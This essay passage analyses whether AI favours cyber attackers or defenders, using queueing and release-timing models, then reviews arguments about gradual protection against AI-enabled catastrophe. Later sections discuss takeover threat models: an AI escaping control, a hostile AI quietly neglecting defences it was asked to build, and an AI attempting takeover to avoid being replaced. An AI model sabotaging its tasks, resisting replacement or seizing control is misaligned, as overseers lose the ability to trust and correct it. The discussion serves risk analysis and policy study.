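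If the number of attackers on each open flaw doubles every week, while the share of flaws still unknown to defenders halves every five days, the flaws disappear faster than the attackers multiply, and old flaws add less and less to the total. If the share halves only every two weeks, then after another week 29% fewer flaws remain but each has twice as many attackers, so attacks on them rise by 41%. Attacks keep rising every week, and the average number of exploits has no upper limit.

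The same argument applies to flaws waiting for a patch. Because every flaw has to get through both stages, the average stays finite only if attacker growth is slower than both the discovery rate and the spare patching rate:

λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ.

Here each attacker attracts others at rate λ, and attackers exploit the flaw and leave at rate θ. Defenders find a flaw at rate δ and can patch at rate μ. New flaws appear at rate γ.

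Cosandal and colleagues illustrate this with a baseline in which attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. When they double both "offensive" and "defensive" AI capability, the average becomes infinite. However, they double only some of the rates. These are the rates at which each attacker attracts others, attackers arrive independently, defenders discover flaws, and defenders patch them. To isolate the effect of AI, they hold fixed the rate at which new flaws appear and the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave.

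Because of that choice, attackers arrive twice as fast but leave at the same rate, so their net growth rate rises almost fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.55. The last two rows of the table apply the paper's formula with the other rates doubled as well.

| What doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery | Spare patching | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attacker arrivals, discovery and patching (the paper's example) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Infinite |
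| The same, plus how fast attackers exploit and leave | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Every rate, including new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

If every rate doubles, the average is again 34, but there are twice as many flaws a year, so the number of exploits a year also doubles. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* that equal automation on both sides can increase the rate of successful exploits.

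The result of 6.6 is too encouraging because it depends on attackers leaving after one success, whereas the PaperCut attacker used the same two flaws to break into hundreds of installations. The infinite result overstates the danger because no product has infinitely many users to attack. By the same formula, the average would return to 34 if defenders sped up only slightly more, by 2.27 times instead of twice. In another version that Cosandal and colleagues analyse, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw and the average stays finite.

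The sharp boundary between finite and infinite also depends on the assumption that patching times are exponentially distributed, which makes very long delays rare. In a dataset of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software, Yun and colleagues found that patching times were heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme delays are much more common than an exponential distribution allows. With such delays, any sustained exponential growth in attackers would make the average infinite, however quickly the typical flaw was patched. The few flaws that stay open longest can therefore account for most of the harm.

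In the paper's example, discovery becomes the bottleneck once AI has sped up both sides. Project Glasswing suggests that patching is the bottleneck instead, since AI found flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers could fix them. Cosandal and colleagues show that a defender with a fixed budget does best by making the discovery rate equal to the spare patching rate, assuming that both cost the same to improve. Most open-source projects should therefore spend their next dollar on fixing flaws. The model leaves out the time users take to install a patch.

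### Cheaper exploits change which flaws to fix first

Attackers can also switch targets when defenders change their priorities. Jiang, Oo and colleagues, in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, built a small artificial game in which an attacker sees how defenders choose what to patch and then decides which exploits are worth paying for.

When exploits were expensive, defenders did better by first patching flaws that attackers were known to be using, but when exploits were cheap, they did better by starting with the flaws that had the highest severity scores. This makes sense because an attacker who can afford many exploits will use several before defenders have evidence about any of them.

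Past attacks can therefore be a misleading test. At one intermediate cost, replaying old attacks made the evidence-first rule look better by 3.0% of the usual loss, but the score-first rule was better by 4.7% once the attacker could respond. The costs are invented, so the game can't be used to decide when CISA should change its priorities. But exploits are getting cheaper, so a patching policy that did well against attackers in 2024 may do worse in 2027. Jiang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of the Linux kernel in which developing a working exploit cost $359 on average.

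### Giving defenders the model first

If equal access to AI can leave defenders worse off, a laboratory could give them a new model before attackers get it. Deadlines for publishing software flaws are an older version of this idea. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a software company should have to produce a patch before a coordinator makes the flaw public. The best deadline gives the company time to write the patch without letting it keep putting the work off.

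Keeping flaws secret protects users very little when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws themselves. In Canann's later model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosure can be the best policy only under this condition. AI is making such searches easier.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether and how to release an AI model, rather than what to do about an individual flaw. In its game, a laboratory chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model to themselves, while attackers use the previous one. The laboratory can also release the model to everybody at once or keep it from both sides.

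The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch over nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. The damage from an attack is proportional to the share of machines still unpatched. The game lasts 48 weeks. The laboratory weighs the damage it prevents against the downside of delaying the public release.

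A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the average times for each side's steps gives the average time that side needs for one flaw if both use the same model. The figures below come from the paper's success rates and include one week for shipping the patch.

| Model | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
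| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

With GPT-4o the defender finishes first on average, and with Mythos Preview the attacker does. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but the list was just as long with GPT-4o. The order reverses because the estimated weekly chance of writing an exploit rises proportionally more, from 4% to 26%, than the chance of writing a patch, which rises from 9% to 31%. Although both sides switch to the same model, the attacker becomes 5.6 times as fast and the defender only 3.4 times as fast.

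When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency (apparently the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes) rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's total loss still falls slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2, presumably because more of the attacks hit machines that are already patched. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which defenders run faster to stay in the same place.

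A head start helps the defender much more. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the loss to 9.5. The best head start is 24 weeks when there are two flaws and 12 weeks when there is one. A 24-week head start provides most of the benefit: it cuts the loss by about 3.5 and lowers attack frequency to 0.27. Keeping the model from attackers for longer would prevent little further damage, while the cost of delay would keep growing.

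### How far to trust the 24 weeks

The success rates are the weakest part of the calculation. Landolt and colleagues obtained them by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and turn benchmark results into weekly chances of success. To test how much the answer depends on these estimates, they varied them as widely as the five personas disagreed. Early access was the best choice in 80–95% of the trials, depending on which model the laboratory was releasing. But five personas of one language model are likely to share its mistakes, so the real uncertainty must be wider.

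The weekly rounds are also too long to represent some current attacks. In the game, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs nearly four weeks on average to write an exploit after finding a flaw. The PaperCut agents, starting from published flaws, needed less than four hours to achieve a first break-in.

The length of the window also depends on the assumed number of flaws and penalty for delaying release. Going from one flaw to two doubles the window because each side can take only one action a week. Mozilla had 271 flaws to fix in Firefox alone, and did not work on them one at a time. Landolt and colleagues could not measure the penalty for delay, so they picked a value from the range in which a limited window is best. The laboratory would have no reason to end the window if there were no penalty, and would release the model immediately if the penalty were high enough. The game is good evidence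 that a head start can help, but not that 24 weeks is the right length.

Installation takes nine weeks whichever model the defender has. That is about a fifth of the total time from starting the search to protecting every machine with GPT-4o, and nearly half with Mythos Preview. Nine weeks is probably too short. The figure comes from an industry report in which fixing a flaw took 63 days on average, but in the game the last machine gets its patch after 63 days and the average machine gets it in about half that time. To match the report's average, installation would need to take about 18 weeks.

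In the game, nobody steals the model and no rival laboratory releases an equivalent. A window of 24 weeks, or about five and a half months, is within the measured open-weight lag of four to seven months. But other companies were selling models comparable to Mythos Preview within four months, or about 17 weeks, and an attacker who got around their safeguards would have ended the head start early. The laboratory would then have gained little protection from the last seven weeks of waiting.

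The game also treats the defender as a single player with full access, whereas Glasswing started with about 50 partners. Even a defender with access may not finish patching in time. At the game's rates for Mythos Preview, and with 18 weeks for installation, the last machine would get its patch 28 weeks after the defender started looking for the flaw. That is about six and a half months, close to the upper end of the open-weight lag.

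## Does gradual protection fail on speed? The argument premise by premise

A head start helps defenders only if they can finish enough of the work before it ends. Some researchers think that for the worst dangers they can't, and that gradual protection would fail even if every defence worked. Put together, their reasons form an argument with five premises:

1. Dangerous AI capability will reach many actors soon after it first appears.
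2. Adequate defences will take longer than that to deploy.
3. AI will not speed up deployment enough to close the gap.
4. Nobody can slow the spread of the capability enough to close it either.
5. One successful attack during the gap would be catastrophic.

Therefore, gradual protection fails even where it is feasible.

No author states the argument in exactly this form. In the bleakest versions, the fear is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people, will escape human control. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, expects five more actors to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first.

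Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect people from bad ones. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AGIs with enough power, and the defenders may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or societal resilience would fix this. That leaves extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, but Byrnes thinks these are unlikely to happen.

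The argument works only if all five premises hold for the same danger. People can easily reach a conclusion that is true of no single danger by combining the short lag in hacking, the slow installation of defenses at water plants and the catastrophic outcome of engineered pandemics.

### Premise 1: dangerous capability will spread quickly

Yudkowsky's premise looks right for hacking. The best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the frontier, so two years may even be too long. However, he was writing about something far more dangerous than a minor hack.

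An attacker with a capable model still has to carry out the attack. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that a cyber campaign stays slow if any part of it does. In biology the slow part is laboratory work, and nobody has measured how quickly AI is removing that obstacle.

Attackers tend to have fewer slow steps than defenders. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy gradually because organisations take years to adopt new technology. But in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through that adoption process.

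If the attacker is the AI itself, there may be no lag. Yudkowsky's central worry is the "first critical try", the first time developers run a system capable of killing everyone. If its goals conflict with theirs, how long other laboratories would take to catch up doesn't matter. Defences would have to be in place before that system existed, and the adaptation buffer would have to come from whatever warning weaker models had given.

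### Premise 2: adequate defences will take longer

Patches take weeks to reach most machines, and pump controllers can stay in use for decades, so defenders are unlikely to protect everything within half a year. But they may not have to, and the premise depends heavily on what counts as "adequate".

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and funds pandemic defence, estimates how much three measures could reduce the transmission of an airborne disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut it fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected another threefold, and boosting the immune system a further 1.5-fold. Together, these would give an 18-fold reduction, enough to stop almost any known airborne disease.

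That result assumes that the measures apply everywhere. If they cover only a share c of the encounters in which people would infect each other, a disease that would otherwise spread from each person to R others now spreads to

R × (1 − c + c/18).

For the outbreak to shrink, this has to be below one. With R at 3, roughly the original strain of COVID-19, the measures have to cover 71% of encounters. With R at 15, typical of measles, they have to cover 99%. A country might reach 71% within a few years of serious effort, but 99% is close to impossible while people still visit each other's homes. The factors are also guesses, and the care-home trial of ultraviolet lamps found far less than a fourfold effect.

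Defenders also have some protection in place when a new capability appears. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing emails. Because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the protection to come from email filters, browsers and operating systems. These already work against human fraudsters, and improving them is quicker than building a defence from scratch.

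Commenting under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Yudkowsky challenged people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some users develop during long conversations with chatbots. "Why was it not *already* built, beforehand?" he wrote. He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

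The psychosis example is weak evidence on its own, because few people had predicted that harm and it is unclear who would have paid for the remedy. A better example is that in May 2026, years after a pandemic had shown why they might need one, American health officials still had no standard procedure for strange genetic sequences in sewage. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, because defenders had the tool beforehand and the delay came in patching the flaws it found.

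### Premise 3: AI will not speed up deployment enough

Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, AIs with their own goals cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with engineered pathogens.

Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous industrial power but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. Similarly, an AI clever enough to defeat all of humanity should be able to help write software without the flaws that let attackers in.

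This is a good objection to the scenario, but it is less reassuring about the next few years because it relies on AI that can already transform industry. Buterin agrees that many of the countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in the world of 2025. An AI that can write exploits but can't install a filter in a classroom speeds up attackers first. Defenders could be in the most danger before AI becomes powerful enough for Buterin's argument to apply.

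Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI of similar strength could deploy the countermeasures fast enough, but doubts that one would exist. He expects the leading companies to have merged or crushed their rivals by then, and he expects a developer that took the time to make its AI trustworthy to be more than three months behind. He thinks a developer six months behind would probably be too late to mount a defence during very rapid progress. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable when building physical infrastructure takes years. Slow construction would also delay an AI that needed factories and robots to take over.

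The two also disagreed about whether a hostile AI would build the defences it was asked for. Kokotajlo thinks it could fund many impressive projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop it. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of the 50 best projects, since an AI that kept missing good ideas would look suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that people would struggle to agree on whether the omissions were sinister. Installing defences faster wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about whether the defenders can trust their own AI.

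#### How much of the work AI would have to speed up

For AI that does what defenders want, a simple formula shows what is at stake. If deployment normally takes D months, and AI makes a share p of that work s times as fast, it now takes

D × (1 − p + p/s).

In the earlier example, a pump controller's software takes five years to replace. Even if AI did all the programming and testing instantly, the job would still take 42 months. To finish within seven months, about the upper end of the open-weight lag in hacking, AI would have to make 98% of the work ten times faster, including the safety certification and the visits to every customer's plant. If AI made all of the work ten times faster, the job would take six months.

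The answer depends much more on whether AI can speed up permits, installation and consent than on how good it becomes at design. Permits are probably the easiest to speed up, because AI could prepare applications and help officials check them, although it can't shorten a consultation period fixed by law. Installation needs electricians or capable robots. Consent may be the hardest, because the owner of a plant can refuse a shutdown however good the plan is.

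The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much less resistance. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals. It also suggests, without offering data, that AI laboratories could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. It concedes that adoption faces more barriers where AI needs robots or refitted factories.

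The evidence about doctors is a poor guide to protection because, while the boldest adopters may well determine how soon AI changes medicine or politics, an attacker can look for the hospital that adopted last. Bureaucratic checks can also be useful. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of machines because nothing slowed its release, and it is not obvious that defenders should want an AI that can persuade officials to skip their checks.

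Defensive AI may also have to work under rules that attackers ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a private security company has few legal options outside its clients' systems, while a hostile AI can copy itself to any server it hacks. A defensive AI may have no legal right to fix a stranger's router even if it knows how. Defenders do have some advantages, including lawful access to money and staff, and the cooperation of the authorities.

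Lohn gives a more hopeful reason to doubt the premise. Attackers are already fast, so defenders may have more to gain from new technology, particularly in installing defences widely. This is plausible where a supplier can update software on millions of machines at once, but less so in a town whose only water engineer has to be present when the controller restarts.

#### What would settle it

Members of the two camps set out what they agree on in a joint essay for the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expect AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually until somebody develops "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Both also think strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. On both views, then, defenders shouldn't count on AI to make installation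 dramatically faster before strong AGI, even though hacking ability has already spread without it.

The joint essay calls for measurements that would show early which future is coming. For defence, the most useful measurements would time each stage separately. If AI is speeding up only design, fixes will appear sooner but pile up, because approvals and site visits will take as long as before. If AI is speeding up every stage, the time from a fix becoming available to 90% coverage should also fall, including at small organisations.

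So far the software data look more like the first case. Reports to open-source maintainers rose sharply during 2026 while patches stayed at about three a day, and the share of exploited flaws that organisations fix within a week has barely changed in years. These figures mostly describe people using ordinary tools, though, so they show where the bottleneck is but not how well AI could relieve it.

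Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their vulnerable cryptography by mid-2027, which will allow a better test of this premise. If they meet that date and hospitals using similar AI tools take as long as ever, the obstacle is probably hospitals' lack of control over their suppliers and equipment. If ordinary hospitals and utilities speed up as well, the premise will look much weaker. For buildings and water plants, somebody would have to set up the comparison, for example by giving some towns AI help with permits and procurement and measuring whether they finish the work sooner than similar towns without it.

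### Premise 4: nobody can slow the spread enough

Narayanan and Kapoor usually disagree with the pessimists, but on this point they support them. They think that restricting access to AI delays the spread of a capability by a few months at most. Like Toner, they expect that a longer delay would require ever stricter controls. Governments would have to license models, ban many open-weight releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that cautious companies can only postpone the deadline, unless progress in computer hardware and software stops worldwide.

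But a delay of a few months can be enough for some defences. If a capability would spread in six months and a defence takes 12 months to install, delaying the spread by another six months closes the gap. If the defence takes five years, the same delay only cuts the gap from 54 months to 48. Slower release therefore helps a browser maker a lot but does very little for the owner of an ageing power station.

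A longer delay might be possible if governments controlled the most advanced chips. Buterin, who is optimistic about defence, still thinks it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive in ten years than in three, and suggests an international treaty on such hardware. Technology that secures hardware against attackers could also help verify the treaty.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that relying on restrictions makes society brittle. If someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the restrictions fail all at once, and the damage is worse if nobody has built other protections. This is a strong objection to using restriction as a substitute for defence, but a weaker one to a short delay that defenders use. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

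### Premise 5: one success is catastrophic

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states this premise in its most general form. If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, strong defences in other domains don't help. For example, perfect cybersecurity doesn't protect against a sufficiently deadly virus.

Most attacks are not like this. After WannaCry, for example, hospitals treated fewer patients for a week and then recovered. The premise is true of only some dangers.

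| Danger | How soon many actors could cause it | Is partial failure survivable? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and ransomware | Already possible, with stronger open-weight models following the frontier by about half a year | Yes, though losses add up |
| Attacks on many power or water plants at once | Uncertain, and well-defended plants remain harder | Usually, if staff can restore service before people run out of water, heat or medical care |
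| An engineered pandemic | Not measured, and laboratory skill is still an obstacle | Perhaps for society as a whole, but millions could die |
| A leading AI that escapes control | Possibly no lag, because the AI itself could attack | Disputed |

On the last row, Yudkowsky believes that a failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. Buterin answers that defences could work without guaranteeing a clean victory, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already has a comfortable position and a lot to lose. Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, but he argues that a country with secure computers and clean air could survive the first strike and still lose the war to an army of robots. Deterrence would also do little against a terrorist satisfied with partial success.

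People might be able to learn from failed takeover attempts. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI which expects its developers to replace it within months might attempt a takeover despite poor odds, because waiting would mean certain defeat. If the attempt failed and people recognised it, they would have a warning that Yudkowsky's account doesn't allow for.

Even for the worst dangers, a gap in protection does not make a catastrophe certain. Suppose attackers make a serious attempts a year, each succeeds with probability q, and the gap lasts G years. If the attempts are independent and come at random, the chance of at least one success is

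1 − e^(−a × q × G).

With two attempts a year and a 5% chance of success each time, a four-year gap carries a 33% risk of at least one success, and a two-year gap carries 18%. Both risks are high, but halving the gap cuts the risk by almost half. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for biology. Still, "too late to be safe" is a bad reason to stop installing protection, because defenders who can't close the gap can still reduce the risk by shortening it or by making each attempt less likely to succeed.

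### A dangerous transition or a lasting disadvantage

Optimists about defence often have the long run in mind. Buterin thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defenders, because developers will eventually use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail. Long before language models, fuzzers were finding flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, and they became standard defensive tools.

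Neither example shows that the transition will be safe. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites on the early internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers also gain at first, and defenders gain later as long as they fix the vulnerabilities they find. AI could therefore make software much safer by 2035 even if attacks do severe damage in 2027.

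The distinction also matters for what speed can achieve. In the invented example above, suppose good defences are in place after four years and cut the yearly risk from about 10% to 0.2%. The chance of catastrophe over 50 years is then 39%, with most of the risk in the first four years. If the defences never come, or never work well enough, the chance is more than 99%. Hurrying is the right response in the first case, but it can only delay catastrophe in the second. Most of Byrnes's reasons for pessimism, such as attack being inherently easier, concern the second case.

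One transition may also follow another. If AI brings a new kind of threat every two years and each takes four years to defend against, defenders will always be in at least one dangerous period, even if they eventually overcome every threat. Their long-run advantage would help against older threats but do little for people facing the newest one.

### What follows from "too slow"

Even if the argument is right about some danger, it doesn't establish what to do, because defenders who would otherwise be late can start earlier, ask for more time, keep the capability from some people, or look for a more drastic measure.

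Starting earlier is the least controversial option. For example, schools and hospitals can buy filters and respirators now. Narayanan and Kapoor list other measures that make sense whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary, including early-warning systems and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They admit that this requires many agencies to work together competently, and that the American government doesn't have a reputation for doing so.

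Slower release and restricted access help most when defenders are nearly ready. Slower release makes everybody wait, while restricted access lets some defenders start at once. Restricted access is the better choice when those defenders can protect many others, as a browser maker can. It does less for a hospital that has to wait for its supplier no matter which model it can use.

Governments can also go after attackers. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, because a system powerful enough to watch everyone could fall into the wrong hands. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all the time. The comparison is fair for crimes where most people survive and can investigate, but it works much less well for a pandemic, because arresting the culprit doesn't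 stop the virus.

The drastic option is a pivotal act, in which whoever first has AGI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky argues that this is necessary and that no gentle action would be enough. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power the real action would need. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* also expects an attempt at a pivotal act. It argues that if AGI spreads to many groups, whoever attacks first probably wins, so the first group to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act even at considerable risk.

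Even if gradual protection is too slow, a pivotal act is better only if it would be ready in time and attempting it would be less dangerous than the gap it was meant to close. If the gap carries a 33% risk of catastrophe and the act has a 40% chance of causing one, living with the gap is safer. Yudkowsky thinks that developers are not on course to control an AI powerful enough to carry out such an act, which suggests that an attempt would be dangerous.

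The researcher Andrew Critch adds that merely planning such an act is harmful. A laboratory that intends to disable everyone else's computers will frighten its rivals into racing to act first, and will have to hire people who are comfortable doing that. Critch prefers a pivotal process shared among many states and companies. His example is an "immune system" for the internet, with much better security and a network of devices that could shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky objected that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague, and asked who would control the devices and what would happen to countries that refused them.

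A pivotal process would face most of the delays that make ordinary protection slow, but its parts could still be useful separately. If ten countries secure their power grids and an eleventh refuses, ten grids are safer. By contrast, a half-finished attempt to destroy the world's GPUs might start a war and leave most of the chips intact.
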